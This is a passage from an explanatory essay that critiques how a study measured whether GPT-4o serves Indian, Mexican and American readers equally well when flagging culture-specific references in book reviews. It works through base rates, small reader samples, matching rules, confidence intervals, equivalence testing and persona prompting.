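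An individual reader would probably see more needless flags than these scores imply. On average, three or four people from each country read a given review. If one of them marked a name and the others knew it, a flag on that name counts as correct for the whole group, although most of them did not need it explained. In two thirds of the individual readings, the reader found no cultural difficulty, so every cultural flag would have been unnecessary.

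This assumes that one reader's mark was enough to put an item into the human reference. Saha and colleagues do not state a minimum, but one mark was probably enough, because the average review had fewer than two readers for each combination of country and genre, and requiring two marks would have left little to score. However, a single mark is weak evidence about a group. If one American non-fiction reader marked an item as unfamiliar, other American non-fiction readers may still have known it.

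Saha and colleagues also do not explain how they grouped readers who reported in the questionnaire that they like both fiction and non-fiction. If these readers counted in both groups, the groups share some marks, which would make them look more alike than they are. If the readers had to choose one genre, a slight preference could determine which profile GPT-4o was tested on. This uncertainty most directly affects the drop for American non-fiction readers, the only result that depends on both country and genre.

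### GPT-4o and the readers answered different questions

Some of the errors would remain even if GPT-4o followed the prompt exactly, because the readers marked their own difficulties while GPT-4o had to predict those of a typical person with their background. The prompt defines CSIs as things uncommon in the reader's culture, and the familiarity scale is based on what most people from that culture know.

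GPT-4o can therefore judge a culture correctly but still be wrong about the particular readers. Suppose that 30% of Americans don't recognise a certain essayist's name. GPT-4o could reasonably leave the name unflagged, since most Americans know it. But if four randomly chosen Americans read the review, there is a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one of them doesn't. If that reader marks the name, GPT-4o's decision counts as a miss, even though it was right about Americans in general. If GPT-4o flags the name instead, there is a 24% chance that all four readers know it and the flag counts as needless.

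The reverse happens with items that are foreign to a culture but easy to understand from the review. An American who has never heard of an Indian festival may still see from the sentence that it is a festival, and so not mark its name as needing a note. GPT-4o would be following its instructions if it flagged the name, since it is uncommon in the USA.

A fairer test would ask GPT-4o and the readers the same question. The pilots showed that people find it awkward to speak for their whole culture, so changing the model's question would be easier than changing the readers'. GPT-4o could estimate what share of American non-fiction readers, for example, would want each phrase explained. Researchers could then compare that estimate with the share who marked the phrase, but they would need far more than two readers per group.

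Despite the mismatch, the scores are useful because they measure reasonably well whether GPT-4o helps individual readers. If it predicts the typical Indian reader well but helps few actual Indian readers, its users will notice only that it doesn't help. The scores are a poorer measure of how much GPT-4o knows about each culture.

### Equitable but low

Saha and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "seems equitably aligned with users from all countries", but that this alignment is low and leaves much room for improvement. They call the results "mixed" in their abstract.

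The paper doesn't specify what a good score would be. A perfect score was unrealistic because readers from the same country barely agreed on which spans were difficult. A useful comparison would treat one Mexican reader's marks as predictions for the other Mexican readers and calculate precision and recall in the same way. If people scored no better than GPT-4o, the low scores would reflect the task more than the model. People would probably do better, given the higher agreement among readers that Pandey and colleagues found. That suggests GPT-4o has room to improve, but it doesn't show how much.

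Saha and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o is equitable applies to countries, and they do not revise it for the American non-fiction readers. They first write that GPT-4o "seems" equitably aligned, then state more firmly at the end of the paper that it "performs equitably across the studied cultures".

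## Can precision differ between groups when the model is equally good for all?

Precision can differ between two groups even when the model finds the same share of difficult references for each and needlessly flags the same share of what each already understands. Precision will be lower, sometimes much lower, for the group that finds fewer things difficult. GPT-4o's lower score for non-fiction readers from the USA may therefore have more to do with those readers, or with how few of them took part, than with a weakness in the model.

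### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose that testers draw up a list of candidate spans, meaning phrases in the reviews that might need a note for somebody. Three numbers describe how the model does on that list for one group of readers:

- *b*, the base rate, is the share of the candidates that the group finds difficult.
- *r* is the model's recall for that group.
- *f*, the false-positive rate, is the share of the remaining, easy spans that the model flags anyway.

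As a share of all candidates, the model's correct flags come to *b·r* and its needless flags to (1 − *b*)·*f*. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

The following example has 100 candidates, and the model has a recall of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.25 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult spans | 30 | 15 |
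| Correct flags (65% of the difficult spans) | 19.5 | 9.75 |
| Easy spans | 70 | 85 |
| Needless flags (25% of the easy spans) | 17.5 | 21.25 |
| Precision | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The model separates difficult spans from easy ones equally well for both groups. Its precision is lower for group B only because that group has fewer difficult spans to find and more easy ones to flag by mistake.

The effect can be even larger with real data. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran a program over stock-market prices to detect the moments of official economic announcements. The program found about two thirds of the real announcements both on the first Fridays of each month and in a wider set of dates. On the first Fridays, 82% of which had a real announcement, 91% of its detections were correct. In the wider set, where only about 10% of dates had one, 18% were correct. The formula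 predicted the 18% almost exactly.

A good precision score can also hide a weakness. If a third group found 45 of the 100 spans difficult, and the model flagged 40% of the other 55, its precision would be 0.57. This is higher than group A's precision, even though the model explains a much larger share of what these readers already know.

For this reason, in their paper on *meval*, a toolkit for testing medical imaging models, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against comparing precision-recall curves between groups with different base rates. In one of their examples, a model that classified skin lesions was significantly more accurate for some groups of patients than for others, seemingly mainly because the groups had different rates of malignant lesions. They found no significant difference in how well the model ranked malignant lesions above harmless ones, a measure that base rates don't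 affect.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recomputing precision as if all groups had the same base rate. With a base rate of 30% for both, groups A and B would each have a precision of 0.53. This calculation requires the false-positive rate, but Saha and colleagues report only precision and recall. Finding that rate would require a list of candidate spans, which a review doesn't include. A 100-word review contains about 5,000 possible spans, most of which nobody would flag. A practical list would include every span that at least one reader or model flagged, for any group.

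### Why the scores cannot all be equal

Rearranging the formula gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to settle a dispute about criminal justice:

*f* = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × *r*

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, every term on the right side of the equation is equal except *b* / (1 − *b*), so their false-positive rates must differ.

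The dispute was about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

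*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about three conditions for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are positive cases. The average score of the positive cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of the negative cases. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of these exceptions nearly holds.

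Groups A and B illustrate the conflict. To reach a precision of 0.53 for group B at the same recall, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate for that group from 25% to 10%. It would then flag familiar things much less often for group B than for group A. If the false-positive rate stayed at 25%, no improvement in recall could raise precision to 0.53, because even a model that found all 15 difficult spans would have a precision of only 15/36.25, or 0.41.

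The one other exception for yes-or-no flags is a model that never makes a needless flag. Its precision is 1.00 for every group, whatever it misses. About half of GPT-4o's flags were needless, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that when the data of two groups differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of such comparisons and still violate another. Even in the rare case where a reading assistant had equal precision and recall for both groups, that would not prove it is fair.

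### Which equality matters for a reading assistant

Which error rate should be equal across groups depends on what happens after a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a medical screening test, where a positive result only leads to further checks, with a decision to detain someone. Equal miss rates may matter most for the test, while equal false-positive rates matter for detention, because each false positive means detaining a person who would not have offended.

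A reading assistant is closer to the screening test. A reader can skip an unnecessary note in a second, but may be stuck without a necessary one. Equal recall is therefore probably the most important of the three, followed by equal false-positive rates. Equal precision is the weakest sign of whether the model is equally good for everyone, but readers do notice low precision. In the example, 69% of the notes that group B receives are useless to them, which is a nuisance even though the reason is how much they already know.

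Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that any of these equalities is necessary for fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have 12.5% coins. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins.

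If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal and the predictor doesn't use room membership, yet it has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90 in room A, and 0.60 for both in room B. The difference arises because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines, only calibration within groups holds in the example.

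The same could happen with readers. It may be fairly safe to predict that an Indian reader needs a note on Hemingway's Lost Generation, but much harder to predict whether an American who likes non-fiction knows a particular collection of Emerson's essays. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that gaps in error rates often reflect such differences between groups more than the quality of the decisions. They also warn that forcing the rates to be equal can leave every group worse off. For example, a reading assistant could equalise precision by adding useless notes for the group with the higher score, which would help neither group.

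Hedden's argument about bias is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether a tool serves people equally well. The people in room B get worse predictions whatever the reason, and a reading assistant that makes worse predictions for some readers serves them less well. Hedden's coins also come with accurate labels, whereas GPT-4o has to estimate how many people know a reference, and its estimates may be less accurate for some groups.

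Researchers could test the calibration of those estimates by checking whether the same share of Indian, Mexican and American readers marked the items that GPT-4o rated as unfamiliar.

### The effect of too few readers

In the examples so far, testers knew what a group finds difficult, but in practice they know only what their recruits happened to mark. If no recruit marked a difficult span, it counts as easy, and a model that correctly flags it loses precision.

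Suppose each reader in a group marks a difficult item with probability 0.4, because some readers know the item and others overlook it. The chance that at least one of *n* readers marks it is 1 − 0.6ⁿ. Suppose also that a model flags 30 items, 20 of which really are difficult for the group, so its true precision is 0.67.

| Readers per review | Difficult items that reach the human reference | Measured precision |
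|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.66 |

Measured recall doesn't change with the number of readers if their marks are independent of what the model detects, because the items readers miss then reduce the matches and the human reference by the same proportion. But readers and models may both be more likely to notice obvious items. Suppose half of the difficult items are obvious, and each reader marks each of these with a probability of 0.6, while the model finds 80% of them. For the subtler half, the figures are 0.2 and 50%. The model's true recall is 0.65, but its measured recall would be 0.71 against the combined marks of two readers and 0.69 against those of four.

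Having too few readers therefore lowers precision and either leaves recall unchanged or inflates it. GPT-4o's overall scores (recall 0.65, precision 0.49) fit this pattern, although a model that flags a lot would also produce it.

Comparisons between countries are fairly safe from this problem because the countries have similar numbers of readers per review. The averages in Saha and colleagues' appendix work out to about 3.5 Indian, 3.9 Mexican and 3.8 American readers. Splitting each country's readers by genre as well brings the average below two per group, and the groups may be uneven. If three American fiction readers but only one American non-fiction reader saw a typical review, the model in the table would score 0.52 for the fiction readers and 0.27 for the non-fiction readers.

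Researchers who test search engines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They can't judge every document in a large collection, so they judge a selection and usually treat the rest as irrelevant. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, deleted more and more judgments from three test collections and found that the standard measures became unreliable when many judgments were missing.

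The gaps in labeling can be very large. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) rechecked two widely used benchmarks, using language models for most of the judging. They found 29,824 relevant passages without labels, compared with 6,976 with them. In an example from Webis' *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (2023), 22.4% of a search system's top results had no judgment. The system's score rose from 0.652 to 0.735 once those results were judged.

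Such gaps also don't affect everyone equally. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* that the selection usually consists of documents that the participating systems ranked highly, so it is biased against systems that did not take part. When testers compare groups of readers, the equivalent bias is against groups with few readers.

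The comparison with search is inexact because a reader goes through the whole review. When they leave a phrase unmarked, they have in a sense judged it and probably understood it. But we don't know whether other people in their group would have understood it too.

Some of the remedies carry over. Buckley and Voorhees proposed a measure that uses only the documents someone has judged. Testers of a reading assistant could similarly show readers the flags that matched nothing and ask whether a note would have helped. Readers may say yes too readily when the note is in front of them, so testers should mix in some notes on things everyone knows.

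*NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for testing search in several languages, drops queries with fewer than three relevant documents because such queries make it hard to tell systems apart. A similar rule would exclude many reviews for a group with one or two readers, because two thirds of individual readings produced no cultural mark. A simpler precaution is to drop readers at random from the larger groups until every group has the same number per review.

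### When the matching rule favours one group

A stricter matching rule lowers both precision and recall because fewer flags count as matches, and a looser rule raises both. The choice of rule doesn't distort a comparison if readers in all groups highlight text in the same way, but it does if one group tends to highlight single names and another tends to highlight whole clauses.

In the invented example below, each group marked 20 items. The model made 27 flags for each group, and 12 of each group's flags were on something the readers wanted explained.

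| | Readers who highlight names | Readers who highlight clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Matches under a strict rule | 11 | 4 |
| Precision and recall | 0.41 and 0.55 | 0.15 and 0.20 |
| Matches under a loose rule | 12 | 15 |
| Precision and recall | 0.44 and 0.60 | 0.56 and 0.75 |

The strict rule rejects most of the good flags for the second group, because the model flagged a name and the reader highlighted the clause around it. The loose rule accepts all 12 good flags, along with 3 flags on words that fall inside a highlighted clause but did not puzzle the reader. The model is equally good for both groups, but its measured precision is lower for the second group under the strict rule and higher under the loose rule.

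Some of the real highlights could cause this problem. For example, one of the spans that Americans marked most often names Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Réunion. Splitting such phrases into single references, as Pandey and colleagues later did, mostly solves the problem.

Testers who can't split the spans by hand can repeat the scoring at several similarity thresholds, such as 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the gap in precision between groups stays the same size, the scoring rule is unlikely to be the cause. Saha and colleagues used only 0.5. The same check would suit other studies that collect highlights, such as *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI-generated stories in five African communities.

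### Why did the score drop for American non-fiction readers?

Differences in base rates between countries would have little effect on precision. According to the appendix, readers had some cultural difficulty in 36% of evaluations in India, 30% in Mexico and 32% in the USA. These are shares of evaluations, not spans, but even if they were base rates for spans, the formula would give precisions of 0.59, 0.53 and 0.55 for a model with a recall of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 0.25. Since the countries also had similar numbers of readers per review, roughly equal precision and recall would be reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's false-positive rates were similar too. This supports Saha and colleagues' conclusion for countries.

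The appendix table doesn't divide readers by genre, so the same reasoning doesn't extend to American non-fiction readers. For them, a small difference in the base rate or in the number of readers per review would be enough to lower precision noticeably. If precision is 0.49 at a base rate of 30%, it falls to 0.39 at a base rate of 22%, with no change in the model's recall or false-positive rate. In the earlier example, going from three readers per review to two would lower precision from 0.49 to 0.40.

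The likely cause depends on which score fell. A lower base rate reduces precision but not recall. If recall fell, GPT-4o probably missed a larger share of what these readers needed, perhaps because it overestimated what they knew. For example, a model would leave Emerson's essays unexplained if it treated them as familiar to a well-educated American who loves non-fiction.

If only precision fell, the readers may have been better informed than others, or GPT-4o may have underestimated what they know. Only the second would be a fault in the model. The two are easy to confuse because readers get notes they don't need either way. The share of familiar things that GPT-4o explains is higher than for other readers if it underestimates this group, but the same if the group is just better informed.

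There is weak evidence that GPT-4o underestimated what non-fiction readers knew. In all three countries, its lists for fiction and non-fiction readers overlapped more than the items the two groups marked themselves. This could mean that it hardly adjusted to genre and explained things to non-fiction readers that only fiction readers didn't know. The evidence is weak because two very small groups will mark different things even if their members are equally knowledgeable on average.

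| Possible cause | Expected effect | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few readers per review | Lower precision, recall level or slightly high | The gap shrinks when all groups have the same number of readers |
| Better-informed readers | Lower precision, recall level | Each reader marks fewer spans, but the false-positive rate matches other groups |
| GPT-4o underrates their knowledge | Lower precision, recall level or higher | The false-positive rate is higher, and readers confirm that they knew the flagged items |
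| GPT-4o overrates their knowledge | Lower recall | Misses cluster on American references such as Emerson |
| Matching rule | Either score may fall | The gap changes with the threshold |
| Chance | Either score may fall | The gap disappears with new readers |

Several of these causes could contribute. A shortage of readers is a plausible one, but all six combinations of country and genre had few readers, and Saha and colleagues report a drop only for American non-fiction readers. To explain this, the shortage would have to be worse for that group than for the other five.

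Researchers may be able to check this with the released data, without recruiting anyone. They could count how many American non-fiction readers saw each review and how many spans each reader marked. If those numbers match the ones for American fiction readers, neither a shortage of readers nor better-informed readers can explain much of the drop. The remaining explanations would be the matching rule, chance and GPT-4o's misjudgements. If the non-fiction readers marked fewer spans each, researchers could then ask them about the phrases that GPT-4o flagged and they left unmarked.

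## How big must a gap be before it counts?

Chance alone may explain the drop for American non-fiction readers. In a study as small as Saha and colleagues', two groups' precision scores would have to differ by roughly 0.2 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Similar scores aren't strong evidence of equality either, because a real gap of 0.10 could easily go undetected in a sample this size. The study reports no margins of error and no test of parity.

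Studies often report scores without a measure of uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, argues that the field has largely treated scores as exact measurements instead of estimates from a sample. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported scores such as precision and recall. Fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

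### The margin of error in one score

A precision score would come out differently with another set of reviews. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square-root term is the standard error. If testers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value.

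For precision, *n* is the number of flags the model made, not the number of reviews or readers. For recall, *n* is the number of items in the human reference. A study can therefore collect hundreds of responses and still base each score on few cases.

Saha and colleagues don't state how many flags GPT-4o made for each group, so the counts here are hypothetical. With 70 flags and a precision of 0.49, the interval is ±0.12, or 0.37 to 0.61. With 35 flags at the same precision, it is ±0.17, or 0.32 to 0.66.

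The study's totals set an upper limit on the number of flags for any one country. Readers from the three countries marked 116 cultural items in total. Even if one country's readers had marked all 116, a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.49 would imply only about 154 flags, assuming each flag matches at most one item. With that many flags, the interval would be ±0.08.

The difference between two groups is less certain than either score, because both scores contain error. With 70 flags per group, the interval for the difference is ±0.17, and with 35 it is ±0.23. The common shortcut of checking whether the two groups' own intervals overlap is too strict. With 35 flags each, the intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of 0.33.

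*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula for language model evaluations in general, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it makes intervals too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In the latter paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worst when scores are close to 0 or 1. Anglin found that with 20 cases and a true score of 0.95, the intervals contained that score only 66% of the time.

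Both papers endorse the Wilson interval, which works roughly as if the testers had seen two extra successes and two extra failures. The choice of interval hardly matters for GPT-4o, because its precision is near 0.5. Its Wilson interval is 0.33 to 0.65, almost the same as before, and it is this wide because there are only 35 flags.

### Flags from the same review or reader

The formula also treats every flag as independent, but flags in the same review share a reviewer, a subject and a handful of readers. If the only Indians who read a certain review follow American politics, flags on its political references will all count as needless for India. If a reader highlights a lot, many flags will count as matches instead.

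Treating related questions as independent can make the margin of error far too small. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions, using Anthropic's models on three tests. The corrected standard error was 10% larger on RACE-H, a reading test. It was three times as large on DROP, where many questions share a passage, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages. GPT-4o's six lists for each review, one per reader profile, resemble the MGSM case, so pooling them as six independent samples would be a mistake.

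Anglin uses a standard approximation, the design effect, for how much grouping increases the variance of a score:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*B* − 1)

Here *B* is the average number of cases per person, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With few people, the multiplier of 1.96 must also be larger.

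Suppose GPT-4o made 70 flags each for India and Mexico, each flag depends on one reader, and ρ is 0.1, about the value in Anglin's main simulations. The eight Indian readers would account for almost nine flags each, and their interval would widen from ±0.12 to ±0.19. The 22 Mexican readers would account for about three flags each, and their interval would be ±0.14. This example is simplified, because three or four people from each country read a typical review, but it shows why the Indian scores are probably the least certain.

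In a larger study, money would probably be better spent on recruiting more Indians than on giving the same eight people more reviews. In Anglin's example, 400 texts give an interval of ±0.043 if each person contributes ten of them, and ±0.093 if each contributes 50.

### Resampling reviews and readers

A bootstrap estimates the margin of error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To compare Indian and American readers, testers could proceed as follows:

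1. Draw 57 reviews at random from the 57 in the study, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw eight Indian and 20 American readers in the same way.
3. Recalculate GPT-4o's score for each country from the reviews and readers drawn, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Both countries' scores should use the same draw of reviews. A review that is hard for GPT-4o regardless of the reader then lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out in the difference. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) uses one draw of conversations for all ten of its languages. It also limits each comparison to conversations with complete results on both sides. A comparison of country and genre groups would need the same rule, because some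 reviews probably had no reader from one of the groups.

If the two groups' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across reviews, Miller's formula for paired data narrows the interval for the difference from ±0.17 to ±0.12 with 70 flags per group. But pairing by review doesn't cancel the noise from readers, because each country has different readers.

Step 2 can understate precision. A draw of eight readers with replacement contains about five different people on average. If one reader's mark is enough to put an item into the human reference, the reference shrinks in every draw and precision falls, as it would in a study with fewer readers. Testers can avoid this by scoring each flag against each reader separately and averaging the results. The scores will be lower, since most readers don't mark most items, but they won't depend on how many people read each review.

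*Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) compares models at labelling grammar, using a large amount of data. Its bootstrap resampled whole batches of text 20,000 times and gave an interval of 80.3% to 84.2% for one of GPT-5.4's precision scores. Differences of a few points can be meaningful with that much data, but not with 70 flags.

The bootstrap doesn't account for variation in GPT-4o's own answers, although this variation was small at a temperature of 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. He recommends instead asking each question several times and averaging the results.

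*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler check. It compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when no real one exists. Testers could likewise split the 20 American readers into two random halves, score GPT-4o for each half and repeat this many times. If the halves often differ by 0.15, a gap of 0.15 between countries is weak evidence of a real difference.

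### Fifteen comparisons

Three countries and two genres make six groups, which can be compared in 15 pairs. Each test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Across all 15 tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 37% for groups of equal size. It would be 54% if the tests were independent, but each group appears in five pairs. Testing recall as well as precision raises the chance of a false alarm further.

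Saha and colleagues did not run 15 tests, but the same problem arises when one group stands out in a chart. In this case, GPT-4o's precision was lowest for American non-fiction readers. Suppose its true precision were 0.49 for all six groups and it made 35 flags for each. The lowest of the six measured scores would then average about 0.38, and there would be a roughly even chance that at least one group scored 0.10 or more below the true value.

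Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Their toolkit applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. With 15 pairs of groups, the clearest difference needs a p-value of at most 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The next needs at most 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first difference that misses its threshold. With 35 flags per group, the largest gap would have to exceed about 0.35, compared with 0.23 without the correction.

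A threshold this strict will miss real differences, as Sutariya and Petersen acknowledge. They reduce the number of tests by comparing each group only with people who differ from it on every trait. American non-fiction readers would be compared only with fiction readers from India and Mexico, and the total number of tests would fall from 15 to six. But this leaves out the comparison with American fiction readers, which would be the best way to find out whether genre matters within the USA. Researchers who suspect a problem with American non-fiction readers would do better to name that one comparison in advance and test it on new readers, which would need no correction.

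### Testing for equality

The argument that GPT-4o is equitable relies on similar scores across countries, which are weak evidence that no gap exists, especially in a small sample. If the true gap in precision between two countries were 0.10, a study with 70 flags per country would detect it only 22% of the time, and a study with 35 flags per country would detect it 13% of the time.

Miller gives a formula for the sample a study needs. For two separate groups with a precision near 0.5, it becomes:

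*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / δ²

Here δ is the gap the study should be able to detect, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the study's power). For a gap of 0.10, *n* is about 390 independent flags per group.

Showing equality requires an equivalence test, in which researchers first choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. The burden of proof is on the claim of equality, so when a sample is too small, researchers conclude that equality hasn't been shown instead of reporting no difference.

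With a margin of 0.10, the required number is:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 430

This gives 80% power if the groups are exactly equal. If the true gap were 0.03, which most people would call trivial, the test would need about 630 flags per group for the same power. With a margin of 0.05, it would need about 1,700 per group even if the groups were equal.

Researchers have to judge the margin, the smallest gap that matters to readers, because they can't calculate it from statistics. A gap of 0.10 in precision means ten more needless notes in every hundred, which many readers would tolerate. Researchers should fix the margin before they see the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, because otherwise they can choose one to suit their data.

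The central study had almost no chance of passing such a test. With 70 flags per country, the 90% interval for the difference in precision is ±0.14, so even identical scores would fail. With 154 flags per country, the maximum, two countries would pass only if their scores differed by less than 0.01. For recall, the human reference contains at most 116 items per country, which gives an interval of ±0.103, also too wide for any result to pass. A paired analysis might narrow these intervals, but accounting for the small number of readers would widen them.

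The similar scores make very large differences between countries unlikely. If GPT-4o's precision were 0.30 for Indians and 0.65 for Mexicans, the study would probably have shown it. A true difference of 0.10 or 0.15 is still quite possible.

### Steadier estimates for small groups

Some researchers won't draw strong conclusions from small groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of advice from language models, says its results for groups of only 35 responses should be read as a rough ranking. In one such group, a model's failure rate was 22.9%, with a Wilson interval of about 12% to 39%.

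A multilevel model makes better use of small groups by estimating them all together. It moves each group's score towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data. In its simplest form:

estimate = *w* × group score + (1 − *w*) × overall average, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the group's score and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across groups. Suppose one group scores 0.35, the average is 0.49 and τ is 0.05. With 35 flags, the group's estimate becomes 0.45, because most of its gap from the average is probably noise. With 400 flags, it becomes 0.38.

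*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends this approach for language model evaluations, particularly when sample sizes are uneven. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows how it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions, and notes that it can also handle the counts of hits and errors behind precision and recall. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that came in related groups, a Bayesian model of this kind was the only method they tried that gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

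A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' true values are draws from one shared distribution, as *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains. If GPT-4o serves American non-fiction readers much worse than everyone else, the hierarchical model will pull their score towards the others and understate the gap. The result also depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from six groups. If τ were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the estimate for the group with 35 flags would be 0.41 instead of 0.45.

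A fuller model can relax the assumption by giving country and genre their own terms:

log-odds(reader marks the flagged item) = average + country + genre + country × genre + review + reader

The review and reader terms account for correlation between flags from the same review or the same reader. The country × genre term captures what is specific to American non-fiction readers, beyond what they share with other Americans and other non-fiction readers. The model shrinks that term towards zero unless the data support a larger effect. Researchers should still publish the raw scores, so that others can see how much the final estimate depends on this shrinkage.

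### Is the sample large enough?

Saha and colleagues defend their sample of 57 reviews and 50 readers as sufficient because they "did not seek to establish concrete quantitative bounds" on how well people understand texts from other cultures. They wanted to show a need for reading assistants and to find out how a model like GPT-4o would perform as one. They add that they had no earlier study of this kind to guide the sample size and had to consider cost. In discussing the study's limitations, they call for a larger study with more languages and cultures.

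The reply works for the first aim. Readers marked a cultural difficulty in 33% of 611 evaluations, with a simple interval of ±4 percentage points. Even if the interval were twice as wide because answers are related, readers would still want cultural help with at least a quarter of such reviews, which is enough to show that an assistant could be useful.

Calling GPT-4o equitable requires some bound on the size of the gap, because parity is a quantitative claim.

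Cost is a reasonable defence for a first study, but a proper test would not be very expensive. Suppose the test needs about 640 flags per group, up from 430 to allow for related flags, and GPT-4o makes two flags per review for each group. The test would then need 320 reviews. At the study's top rate of £8 for 12 reviews, paying four readers from each of the six groups to read every review would cost about £5,100, before platform fees and staff time. The original 761 responses cost about £500 at the same rate.

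## Does the model adapt to the reader it is told about, or to a stereotype?

GPT-4o seems to adapt its notes to a reader's country to some extent, but there is little sign that it adapts them to genre. The similar scores for India, Mexico and the USA are not enough to tell whether it adapts to country. An assistant that gave everyone the same notes could also score about equally for all three if readers there found many of the same things difficult, as they did with the most frequently marked spans.

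### Telling a model who the reader is

Sociodemographic prompting means telling a model a user's country, tastes or other traits so that it adapts its answer. Saha and colleagues used it to have GPT-4o advise readers such as a fiction lover from urban Mexico. The method requires no training and no data about the individual, so it is the obvious way to serve a new user.

Naming a country changes how models answer. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a survey that researchers use to compare national cultures. Most of the models answered more like Americans when the prompt named no country. When it named one, seven of the eight moved closer to the answers expected for that country, although they had trouble with Japan and China.

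The method's best-known weakness is that results depend on the prompt's wording. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) compares hand-written cultural prompts with ones optimised by software. The optimised prompts brought answers closer to the survey data in most settings, so a hand-written prompt can understate what a model can do. Small changes to the described population also affect the results. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 estimated norms for students and for the general population in 54 societies. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.73, though some of the difference may be correct because students differ from other people.

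Saha and colleagues report results for a single hand-written prompt. The prompt's wording could therefore have caused some of GPT-4o's errors, and perhaps some of the drop for American non-fiction readers.

A profile can also help some groups and harm others. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts from the perspective of people of a given gender, age, race or education. Averaged over all groups, the profiles made little difference to models trained to follow instructions. But the profiles moved the ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups.

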